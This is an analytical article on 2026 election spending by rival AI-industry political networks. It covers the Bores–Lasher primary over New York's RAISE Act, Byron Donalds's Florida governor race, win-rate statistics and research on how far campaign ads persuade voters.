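The argument that state laws would create a patchwork of rules was stronger against the original bill than against the law Hochul signed. The original bill would have banned releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk. New York's attorney general and a developer could have disagreed over whether a model was safe enough to release, and another state might have set a different standard. Under the final version, New York and California, the two largest states with such laws, require similar documents. Some deadlines still differ, but a company that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident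 also meets California's, which is 15 days.

The network eventually supported the final version of the law, so its continued campaign against Bores is hard to see as an attempt to stop it. In Congress, though, he could have pressed for stricter national rules.

### The first ads

Bores entered the race in October 2025. In November, Leading the Future announced that it would spend heavily to defeat him, making him its first target. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign his bill, so other politicians involved with the bill had reason to notice the announcement.

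Think Big's first ad ran in December and cost nearly $120,000, according to a City & State report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Think Big then spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about Palantir. The ad claimed Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations."

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter calling these statements false and defamatory. He says he quit Palantir during Trump's first term because of concerns about its immigration work. Both sides agree that he worked for a company that served ICE, but they disagree about his role. In the ad, Think Big said he had built and sold the technology himself, which is a much more serious charge in a Democratic primary than having worked for the company.

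By February 19, Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores. Jobs and Democracy entered the race that day with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

A Leading the Future spokesperson later told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, and put their support for Bores at $21 million across five super PACs (The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). The claim about who started it is wrong for this race, since Think Big had been attacking Bores for two months before Jobs and Democracy spent anything on him. It makes more sense for the wider dispute. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology trade group, argues that Leading the Future itself was a response to Anthropic's support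 for state AI laws. But supporting a bill is quite different from buying attack ads.

### How Bores used the attacks

Bores made the network's opposition part of his case for election. He told City & State (2026) in April that it was "not fun" to get daily messages about "what an awful person this mysterious Alex Bores is." But he was eager to tell voters that Trump donors were paying for the messages. He and others thought the attacks might help him as much as they hurt.

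That was a reasonable theory in a field of eight. Most voters had probably not heard of Bores in December, and a Democrat can benefit from being attacked by groups that Democratic voters dislike. A week before the primary, he published an essay titled "Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign." The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) summarizes it as a warning that other politicians would be watching the result. Filings don't support the $10 million figure. The Associated Press counted $7.6 million the day after the essay was published, and the final total was about $8.2 million.

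The attacks also helped him raise money, though their effect is hard to separate from that of his record on AI. By early June, employees of five large AI and technology companies had made 122 donations to his campaign, worth about $357,000, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Anthropic employees gave $186,000, and OpenAI employees gave $57,500 even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund the ads against Bores.

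Much larger support came from super PACs. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, started one called You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, WYSU reported. Moments into a debate on June 4, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests supporting him (Fortune (2026)). More AI money was now supporting Bores than opposing him, although he had campaigned on the theme that such money should not buy elections.

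### Spending by date and by group

The table gives cumulative totals for the two networks' committees.

| Date | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | About $0.1 million | None |
| February 19, 2026 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| April | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $3.0 million |
| June 9 | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
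| End of the race | $8.2 million | $13.2 million to $15.0 million |

The June 9 figures come from filings that Think Big and Jobs and Democracy made on June 10. Think Big's filing counts only 2026 spending, so it omits the first ad.

Think Big outspent Jobs and Democracy at every point until the last two weeks. It spent almost $4 million more between early June and about June 12, then nearly stopped. Citation Needed lists only one Think Big expense against Bores dated June 12 or later, $70,738 for mail.

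Jobs and Democracy, by contrast, provided most of its support for Bores late in the race. At least $9.3 million, about 70 percent of the lower total, came after June 9. The late money paid for television, digital and newspaper ads, and $3,330 of it went to a billboard on a truck. Early voting began on June 13, so some New Yorkers had voted before they could see much of this advertising. The late ads also competed for attention with all the other ads running in Manhattan by then. For both reasons, the final totals probably exaggerate Bores's advantage. Through most of the spring, when voters were forming an impression of him, his critics were spending more than Jobs and Democracy was.

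Several other groups took part.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Support Bores | $13.2 million to $15.0 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | Support Lasher | $10 million |
| Think Big | Oppose Bores | $8.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | Support Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | Support Bores | At least $0.6 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Support Bores | At least $0.3 million |

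The sum for former mayor Bloomberg is a contribution, while the others are expenditures. Together these groups account for roughly $36 million to $37 million. Total outside money exceeded $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

### Was Public First's support $13 million or $15 million?

Citation Needed puts Jobs and Democracy's support for Bores at $13.2 million, while Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) puts it at $15.03 million. Both trackers use FEC filings and count the same committee, so including Larsen or other allies doesn't explain the difference of about $1.8 million.

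Jobs and Democracy PAC's own reports contain at least one error that could inflate a total. In August, the committee told the FEC in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* that a vendor had fully refunded a digital ad purchase. The committee had reduced the amount to zero in one report, but the filing software kept the original amount in another, so a tracker could count an ad that never ran, depending on which report it used. The letter doesn't give the amount or name the candidate, and it concerns April 1 to June 3, before most of the spending on Bores. The refund may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

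Duplicate entries may also explain the difference. Citation Needed's list for June includes six digital ad purchases of $294,142, five of $114,285 and several other repeated sums. If only one entry for each amount were genuine, the rest would total about $2.6 million, which is more than the difference. But a committee can divide a large order into equal parts, so some of the repeats may be real.

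The committee's spending for Bores can also be checked against its bank balance. It began April with about $1 million, received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC over the next three months, and ended June with about $1.3 million, Axios reported. It therefore can't have paid out much more than $13 million in that quarter. Adding the $450,000 from February puts the upper limit for Bores at roughly $13.5 million by the end of June. The actual figure would be lower, because the committee also paid for overhead and Colin Allred's runoff in Texas.

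This favors the lower figure but doesn't rule out $15 million, because a committee must report an ad when it runs even if the bill is unpaid, and Jobs and Democracy might have settled some June bills over the summer. Its total spending through September, $20.1 million, is consistent with either figure. About $13 million is the better estimate of what it spent on Bores, and $15 million is best treated as an upper limit.

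The two networks spent about $21.4 million against each other, based on the lower figure. News reports of $23 million use the higher figure. The $27 million total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also includes spending by the other groups supporting Bores. That headline is misleading because neither company is known to have funded the ads itself.

### The result, the polls and Lasher's other advantages

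Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts Bores at about 35 percent and reports that Lasher led him by roughly four points when news organizations called the race shortly after 10 p.m. Schlossberg came a distant third.

Bores was still competitive in the polls in late May, despite the attacks. In April, with $2.4 million already spent against him, he was one of four candidates who led the field in polling, fundraising and local media attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Most observers by then expected a contest between him and Lasher. The Verge reported that an Emerson College poll of May 21 had the two roughly tied.

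Polls from before December would be a poor baseline for measuring the ads' effect. Bores had been a candidate for only two months by then, and his support would have depended mostly on how many people recognized his name. It could have risen from a low starting point even if the ads lost him votes. The attacks may also have contributed to the rise. WYSU concluded that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile.

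The change between the May poll and the result is also hard to interpret. Bores went from roughly even to four points behind, a difference well within the usual error of a House primary poll. During those weeks, Think Big spent millions against him, his allies spent considerably more for him, and undecided voters made up their minds.

Lasher had several advantages that had nothing to do with AI:

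- Nadler endorsed him on February 9. After more than three decades in office, the congressman was well placed to influence the choice of his successor.
- Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had once worked, paid for a large advertising campaign. In April his super PAC had already spent $4.3 million, nearly twice as much as Think Big.
- Hochul, another former employer, joined him at his victory party, as did the city comptroller, Mark Levine, an ally.
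- Lasher came from the Upper West Side and Bores from the East Side. City & State (2026) had expected the race to divide along those lines, and its report on the result named the West Side first among the winners.

Any of these could have made a four-point difference in a close race, and Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win. Think Big's effect is especially hard to isolate because Bloomberg paid for positive ads for Lasher, who benefited most from the attacks on Bores. Think Big's ads may also have moved some voters to Schlossberg or Conway, which would have hurt Bores without adding to Lasher's total.

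### What the network gained

City & State counted OpenAI among the night's winners, alongside Lasher and Bloomberg. Axios wrote that the result was neither a simple success for AI money nor a sign that future candidates would avoid the issue.

The network may have succeeded even if its ads didn't decide the race. Molly White of Citation Needed told WYSU that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous impact on AI law. She said the money was meant to influence other politicians, and whichever side won could use the victory as a threat. By that measure, the network achieved its aim: Bores lost after it named him as a target seven months in advance and attacked him with whatever would hurt him among Democrats. Any state legislator considering a strict AI bill can now see that its sponsor may face $8 million in attack ads over an unrelated part of his career. Money from the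 other side may not be enough to counter those ads, since Bores lost even though technology groups spent about twice as much supporting him as was spent opposing him. Because the margin was small, nobody can show that the attacks made no difference.

The donors wanted fewer votes in Congress for strict AI rules, and Bores's defeat did little to achieve that. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. After his victory he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, according to Rogelberg, and told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He may be freer to vote for regulation than Bores would have been, because nobody can say that an AI network put him in office. The campaign also made a little-known assemblyman a national figure and drew attention to the network's donors. Bores said in his concession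 statement that the "AI oligarchs" had set out to frighten people and had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back."

Bores was presenting a defeat favorably, and the claim about the public goes too far. In a Blue Rose Research survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. Some of Bores's voters were presumably choosing him as an East Side assemblyman or an opponent of Trump's donors. Public First also missed its goal, which Kovacevich told Rogelberg was to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion."

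The network left Lasher alone even though he supported the same law, which is the stronger objection to the idea that the warning succeeded. If the threat applies only to the person who leads on a bill, other legislators can still provide the votes to pass it, as long as someone is willing to sponsor it. Public First spent money partly to make sure that someone would be. Kovacevich said that a politician who pushes for AI rules without the industry's input can expect opposition from Leading the Future but can also count on help from Public First.

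How credible that offer remains depends on whether Public First would spend this much again. Kovacevich doubted there would be another fight like it, and he was right about the size. In November the two networks took opposite sides in Florida's 25th District. Think Big spent $259,574 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, and Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on his Republican challenger, Scott Singer, according to Sataua. Moskowitz won. Together the networks spent about a twentieth of what they had spent in Manhattan.

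## Byron Donalds and the Florida governor's race

Leading the Future and Public First both supported Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor. Donalds, a Republican congressman from Naples, had Trump's endorsement and a large lead in the polls before either network spent anything on him. In February 2026, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support him through a state committee, so the money does not appear in the totals for its federal races.

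### The AI bill that the Florida House stopped

Governor Ron DeSantis, who was term-limited, was one of the few prominent Republicans who wanted stronger state rules on AI. His "AI Bill of Rights" dealt mainly with children and chatbots. *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (Caputo, 2026) explains that it would have barred companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship, from talking to minors without a parent's consent. The bots would also have had to remind users that they weren't talking to a human. Companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation before they could face fines of $50,000. A company that recklessly let a child use the service without consent might also have owed the child up to $10,000.

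These were consumer protections, much narrower than the safety duties in New York's RAISE Act. The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on March 4, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026) page. The House never took it up, and it died there on March 13. DeSantis tried again in a special session. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the refiled bill 37 to 1 on April 28. It failed in the House the next day.

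The main obstacle to the bill was House Speaker Daniel Perez. In March he told reporters that "the federal government should take care of AI," according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). The Trump administration had also contacted him to discourage the bill. Leading the Future's endorsement of Perez became public on April 23, five days before the Senate's second vote. He had stated his position weeks earlier, so the endorsement looks like a reward for it.

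These votes help explain why an AI political network would enter a governor's race. One chamber supported the bill almost unanimously, and it failed because the speaker of the other chamber opposed it. A different speaker might let it through, especially if the next governor pushed for it as hard as DeSantis did.

### Donalds on AI

Donalds was enthusiastic about the industry. At a campaign event in March, he asked whether Florida would "embrace the next wave of innovation" or "put our heads in the sand," according to *GOP gubernatorial primary election seems a foregone conclusion* (Perry, 2026). He also supported building more data centers in the state.

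Donalds was much less clearly an ally on preemption. In February, the month of the pledge, he said on Fox Business that Florida should lead on AI because he didn't want California, New York or Illinois to (Bakich, *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI*, 2026). On June 1 he went further, saying that "the states do need to lead" in setting the rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). He called this a slight disagreement with Trump, and said that as governor he would look at DeSantis's bill again the following year.

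In private conversations and questionnaires, however, Donalds had endorsed a light-touch federal standard, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wanted Florida to act only until Congress did, and he told the Miami audience that it was hard to get good policy through Congress. But he never had to say publicly what he would do if a federal law overrode Florida's, so both networks could claim him as an ally.

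### A committee at a Staples store

American Mission Florida registered with the state in February 2026. It listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its main address and Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser since 2009, as its chair. WGCU's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026) found nothing in Furst's ethics disclosures to suggest close ties to the AI industry, and this appeared to be the only political committee he chaired. He did not answer calls or text messages asking why he was involved.

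Leading the Future gave the committee $3 million on March 4, the day of the Senate's first vote on the AI bill. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the network had announced its pledge about a month before. The committee put about $2 million into pro-Donalds ads that month. Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) describes broadcasting records of the purchases, which include about $63,000 for 15-second ads and a similar amount for 30-second ads, both on one Tampa station from early March to early April.

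Published reports account for only $3 million of the $5 million pledge. In mid-August the ad analytics firm AdImpact put the network's advertising for Donalds at more than $2 million, which suggests the network had bought little since March. Leading the Future did not respond when a reporter asked in July about the rest of the money. It may have spent more in the fall, but the pledge alone is not evidence that it did.

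Several news reports described the pledge as money already given. Bakich wrote in February that the super PAC had donated $5 million to the campaign, Caputo called it a donation, and the Miami Herald said Donalds had received at least that much. A $5 million contribution to his campaign account would have been illegal. The money reporters have traced went to a separate committee, which bought its own ads.

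### Florida's rules

Florida lets a donor give at most $3,000 to a candidate for statewide office. But a candidate can set up a closely affiliated "political committee," which may accept donations of any size. *A billionaire wires to the rescue* (Garcia, 2026) calls the system farcical because the hedge fund executive Ken Griffin could give $15 million to Donalds's committee despite the limit.

Federal super PACs must stay independent of campaigns, but in Florida a candidate's allies can run a committee that raises unlimited money. Leading the Future could therefore have given to Friends of Byron Donalds, the committee linked to his campaign. It funded American Mission Florida instead, which let it keep control of the message.

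Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WGCU that moving money among committees was "a form of political money laundering" because it made donors harder to trace. That is a fair description of the general practice, but this chain was rather short, since American Mission Florida had only one donor, whose federal reports named the Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The delay was a bigger problem for voters. The Tech Oversight Project described the Florida committee as "previously unreported" when Leading the Future's federal filing appeared in mid-April, after the first ads on the Tampa station had ended.

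Governor is not a federal office, so American Mission Florida's ads do not appear in federal filings as independent expenditures. The network's $37.6 million total therefore excludes them, as does Sledge's analysis, which covers congressional races. Adding the transfer, which was roughly twice what the network spent on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, would bring the network's spending to about $40.6 million.

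### Two sets of ads for one candidate

The Leading the Future network's ads promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said Donalds understood that "Florida's future depends on embracing American innovation," but the ads did not make that argument.

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the rival network, began advertising for Donalds in mid-July and had spent more than $2 million by mid-August. Its ad did discuss AI, praising him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from the technology. A Florida Republican could have seen one ad recommending Donalds as Trump's choice and another praising him for resisting Washington, both from groups seeking to influence AI law.

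The ad seems to have been part of a larger campaign. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that Public First Action would support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, starting with more than $7 million in advertising. The campaign featured Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida.

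Chris Stewart, who leads Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role in regulating AI. Donalds's statements in June were consistent with that, but not everything he had reportedly said in private was. Insurance Journal reported that Public First also wanted to counteract Leading the Future's influence. If Donalds was going to win anyway, matching Leading the Future's spending would keep him from having only one group of AI donors to thank. Bela Sullivan of the campaign finance group Issue One said the two sides disagreed on policy but "they agree money gets you in the room."

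Anthropic's restriction on its gifts to the group covered state elections too, so any money spent to elect Donalds should have come from other donors, most of them undisclosed.

Donalds's campaign denied that either side could influence him. His communications director, Gates McGavick, said Donalds "answers to no one but the people of Florida."

### The primary

Donalds's Republican rivals criticized him over his support from the AI industry. In May, Paul Renner, a former speaker of the Florida House, accused him of "racing to turn Florida into the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost." *Fact-checking Florida Republicans’ Sunshine State Showdown* (Sherman and Putterman, 2026) reports that Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, attacked him over the pro-AI super PAC's money at a party gathering on June 27. Collins's supporters also used AI to make an ad that showed Florida under Donalds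 full of data centers and marijuana dispensaries.

By July, Garcia's *Chink in the armor* (2026) described the more than $5 million that data center interests had spent supporting Donalds as a liability. More than 20 local governments in Florida had voted to reject large data centers by early August. Donalds filed legislation to make developers pay the costs, and told builders in an ad that if they didn't protect Floridians "you won't build data centers, period." He evidently thought he needed some distance from data centers, the industry's least popular product.

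He still won the August 18 primary easily, with 47.8 percent of the votes counted that night in a field of 11 (Central Florida Public Media's *Donalds claims GOP primary victory in gubernatorial race* (2026)). Florida has no primary runoff, so he didn't need a majority. Collins received about 25 percent and James Fishback, an investor, about 10 percent, according to the Osceola News-Gazette's *ELECTION 2026 — Donalds, Jolly win Governor primaries* (2026).

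The AI networks probably had little to do with that result. Donalds had led the Republican field since Trump endorsed him in February 2025, a year before Leading the Future made its pledge. A Tyson Group poll in July 2026 put him at 48 percent, almost exactly his share of the vote in August, with a quarter of voters undecided. A five-poll average had him at 43 percent, so he may have gained a few points at the end. Either way, most of the undecided voters went to Collins, who had been at about 10 percent. Ads for Donalds could have kept some of his supporters from leaving, but he won by more than 20 points.

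### How much the money mattered in November

The general election was far closer. The Associated Press called it for Donalds when he had 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent for the Democrat, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman. Trump had carried the state by 13.1 points two years earlier. In a race this close, almost anything that moved votes might have decided the result, so the AI money should be compared with all the other spending. The figures below come from Garcia and run to late October, except those for the two AI networks.

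| Money in the governor's race | Amount |
|---|---|
| Friends of Byron Donalds, from all donors | $150.1 million |
| Ken Griffin's share of that | $15 million |
| Share from Jeff Yass, an investor in TikTok | $7.5 million |
| Share from the prison company GEO Group | $4.5 million |
| Leading the Future's transfer to American Mission Florida | $3 million |
| Public First Action's ads for Donalds, to mid-August | More than $2 million |
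| Jolly's committee, from all donors | $13.3 million |

Leading the Future's $3 million equaled 2 percent of what Donalds's own committee raised, so he could easily have paid for the network's ads himself. The full $5 million would have been about 3 percent of that total and a third of what Griffin gave. *Florida stays red* (Payne, 2026) reports that Donalds outraised Jolly by more than $150 million in the final count.

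The money would have been more useful in the spring. WGCU reported that Donalds had raised $22 million through March, so $3 million was a considerable addition at that point. In August, Insurance Journal listed the two AI groups among the race's top advertising spenders, ahead of his Republican opponents. But their contribution was largest relative to his fundraising when he was in the least danger. The ads that reporters documented ran before the primary, months before the close vote in November.

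The association with AI may also have cost him votes. *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026) lists data centers among the main issues. Jolly proposed a one-year moratorium on new ones, while Donalds wanted to let communities decide and make developers cover the utility costs. But Jolly could have attacked that position without mentioning a super PAC, and frustration with Trump and the cost of living was probably a bigger problem for Donalds. By September, Donalds had removed pictures of the president from his website. The network's ads had promoted Trump's endorsement, which suited the primary much better than the general election.

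Jewett thought the donors wanted access to someone they expected to win. That motive explains the choice of Donalds better than a plan to change the result does. It would also explain why Leading the Future's spending seems to have slowed after March, since the group had already shown its support.

### Other state races

Fortune reported at Leading the Future's launch that the group planned to work in both state and national politics. American Mission Florida is the only state committee known to have received money from the group, and Axios's breakdown of the group's first-quarter transfers shows no other.

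The network's endorsements of Perez and two Georgia state senators do not show that it spent money on them. Its accounts also show a limit on what it could have spent. The lead committee paid out roughly $12 million beyond its transfers to the two main arms. About $6 million of that remains after subtracting the money for Florida, the nonprofit and, probably, Building the Future. The remainder had to cover the lead committee's own staff, lawyers and polling, any other state races, and any further payments on the Florida pledge.

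## Whether the spending changed who won

By early July 2026, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 primaries and lost only one, that of Jesse Jackson Jr., according to CNBC. Most of the candidates were favorites, and many would have won without the network's help, which makes the record less remarkable.

### Why a win rate misleads

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, shows how large the distortion can be. After the November election, its spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White separated the competitive races from the rest and got slightly different totals.

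| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was favored | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

A network can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Weighting each race by the money spent on it removes most of this effect. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

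The same pattern appears in the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) classed 61 percent of their contests as safe bets, but those contests received only 18 percent of the money. None of the major networks backed an underdog, so they could expect to win most of their races even if their ads had no effect.

### Leading the Future's primaries

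White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a Toss-up or Lean, and a primary as competitive if the polls were close. Many House primaries have little public polling, so in the table below, a primary is competitive if the top two candidates finished within 15 points of each other. The favorites are incumbents, candidates whom reporters considered clearly ahead, and candidates who won easily or took a majority against several opponents.

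| Type of primary | Races | Went the network's way | Network's spending | Share of spending that went its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 5 | 4 | $11.6 million | 88% |
| Favorites | 13 | 13 | $7.9 million | 100% |
| Hard to classify | 2 | 2 | $1.7 million | 100% |
| Total | 20 | 19 | $21.2 million | 93% |

The competitive races are those of Alex Bores, Melissa Bean, Laurie Buckhout, Barry Moore and Jackson. The races of Ben McAdams in Utah and Jay Feely in Arizona are hard to classify. The network spent roughly three-quarters of its primary money on the 20 races and most of the rest in smaller amounts on other candidates.

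On this measure Leading the Future did much better than Fairshake, succeeding in four of five competitive races. But with only five races, coin flips would do at least as well about 19 percent of the time. The dollar-weighted figure depends even more on one contest, since the campaign against Bores accounts for 71 percent of the money in the first row. Without that campaign, only 58 percent of the spending in competitive primaries went to winners.

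A different definition would change the numbers somewhat. White counts Andy Barr's Senate primary in Kentucky as competitive, although he won by 36 points, and Jim Kingston's race in Georgia looked uncertain when the network paid for its ads. Including both races would make the record six of seven. The table also leaves out Darline Graham's August runoff in South Carolina, because the published totals combine spending on her runoff with spending on the general election. She won the runoff by less than five points, so it would count as another success.

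A more basic problem with using the final margin to identify favorites is that the ads may have affected it. If ads turned a close race into an easy win, the winner would be classed as a favorite and the ads' success would be missed. Polls taken before the ads ran would be a better guide, but few of these primaries had them.

### What research finds about campaign advertising

Researchers can measure the effect of ads more directly by comparing similar voters who did and did not see them. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments, nine of them new, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. On average, the contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

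The main exceptions were contact long before election day, whose effect faded, and unusual races in which a candidate held very unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasion was possible in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on a party label. But most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so they provide little evidence about television.

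*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighboring counties that were in different television markets, and so saw different numbers of ads, in elections from 2000 to 2018. It found that television ads changed votes, mainly through persuasion rather than turnout. The effects were much larger in races for lower offices, such as state treasurer, than in presidential races. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) made a similar comparison and estimated the presidential effect at about half a percentage point for an advertising advantage of one standard deviation.

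Two other experiments give a sense of how much an ad can do and for how long:

- Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign, including its primaries, to about 34,000 people. Seeing one ad changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.
- Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to randomize when and where it ran about $2 million of early ads. The heaviest advertising raised his support by about five points, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week or so later.

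These findings support the network's preference for primaries in open House seats and suggest that a Senate general election is a poor place to spend money. None of the studies tested AI super PACs in House primaries, though, so they can only show which claims about the network are plausible.

### The numbers in the Bores race

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 percent to 35. To change the winner, Think Big's ads would have needed to move about 2 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher, or about 4 percent from Bores to other candidates.

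Two percent is nearly three times the average effect of seeing one ad in the 2016 experiments. But voters in Manhattan could see Think Big's ads many times over six months, and they knew much less about Bores than 2016 voters knew about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. An effect that large is quite plausible, but it is far from certain because repeated ads have diminishing returns and the effects of early ads fade.

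Groups supporting Bores spent at least $17.4 million, compared with Think Big's $8.2 million. If each dollar had the same effect whichever side spent it, and Think Big's ads lowered his margin by four points, then his supporters' ads raised it by about eight and a half. In that case, without AI money on either side, he would have lost by about eight and a half points instead of four.

So Think Big may have changed the outcome even though the AI money as a whole helped Bores. The assumption of equal effects is crude, especially because so much of the money supporting him arrived after early voting began. Some of that money might also have come only because Think Big opposed him.

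### From the primaries to November

After the March primaries, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Buckhout and two Texans, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, would run in "red seats," all but guaranteeing three new lawmakers friendly to OpenAI. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said the three "will be champions for innovation in Congress." Gober and Steinmann won, but Buckhout lost in her North Carolina district, which already had a Democratic congressman.

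| Candidate | Seat | Network's spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.6% to 51.1% |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York's 15th | $1.1 million | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas's 10th | $747,550 | Won, 53.8% to 46.2% |
| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona's 1st | $616,448 | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana's 1st | $590,428 | Lost, about 45.7% to 51.5% |
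| Tom Sell (R) | Texas's 19th | $578,986 | Won with 69.5% |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas's 8th | $511,025 | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina's 1st | $509,000 | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida's 25th | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas's 32nd | $129,367 | Won |
| Chris McGowan (R) | Iowa's 4th | $103,000 | Won |

Flint lost to Sam Forstag, a Democrat, in a seat that Republicans had held. The network had paid for ads in Buckhout's primary, but *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists no general election spending by the network to support her. The Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election, more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated.

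The network spent about $1.7 million supporting Flint, Buckhout and Feely, or 15 percent of what it spent supporting the primary winners counted earlier. None of the three was elected to Congress. The network's strategy worked better in safe seats, where the primary winner usually won the general election.

The Senate candidates the network backed in primaries were mostly in safer states. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) listed seven Senate seats that Democrats had flipped by the morning after the election. The list included South Carolina but not Kentucky, Louisiana, Montana, Oklahoma, Alabama or Wyoming, where the network had paid for ads in Senate races.

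### The retreat to safe seats

In July, when the lead committee still had $31 million, Axios wrote that the biggest spending might still be ahead, but it didn't happen. By October 26, the network had spent $7.4 million on general elections and still held $34 million in cash, Sataua reported. The network ultimately spent about $10 million on them, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." On this view, the network stayed out of close races because its support had become a liability. Sledge suggested that the fight over Bores may have led the industry to keep a lower profile.

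The backlash probably mattered, but there are other good reasons to avoid close general elections. Helping one party win the House makes enemies in the other, and the network wanted allies in both. Ads in general elections also tend to have little effect. And the network had preferred safe seats from the beginning, with a few exceptions, including Buckhout's race.

The network's spending in South Carolina is also hard to explain as part of a retreat from bad publicity. In October it put millions of dollars into a close Senate race there, where its candidate's support for data centers was already an issue. A group mainly concerned with avoiding the backlash would have stayed out of that race.

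### The South Carolina Senate race

Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator since 2003, won his primary on June 9 and died on July 11. Trump recommended Graham's sister, Darline, as his replacement, and Governor Henry McMaster appointed her two days after Graham's death. She had been a commissioner for the South Carolina Commission for the Blind and had never served in Congress.

She then ran for a full term with Trump's endorsement. She came first in the special Republican primary on August 11 with 32.8 percent, ahead of Ralph Norman, a conservative congressman, who won 24.6 percent. Trump held a rally for her before the August 25 runoff, and McMaster and the third-place candidate, Russell Fry, endorsed her. She beat Norman by 52.4 percent to 47.6, a margin of about 18,000 votes.

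The AI network had begun supporting Darline Graham by then, and by late September its spending had passed $1.1 million. In mid-October Building the Future joined American Mission in advertising for her. *The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026), described her election as the data center industry's first goal when it started spending on elections. By the end of the month she had received more than three times as much money from pro-AI groups as any other candidate, according to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026).

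Published totals for the network's support range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million. The highest, Citation Needed's final count, probably includes late spending missing from the others. A Republican super PAC separately put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million*, so the two amounts are easy to confuse.

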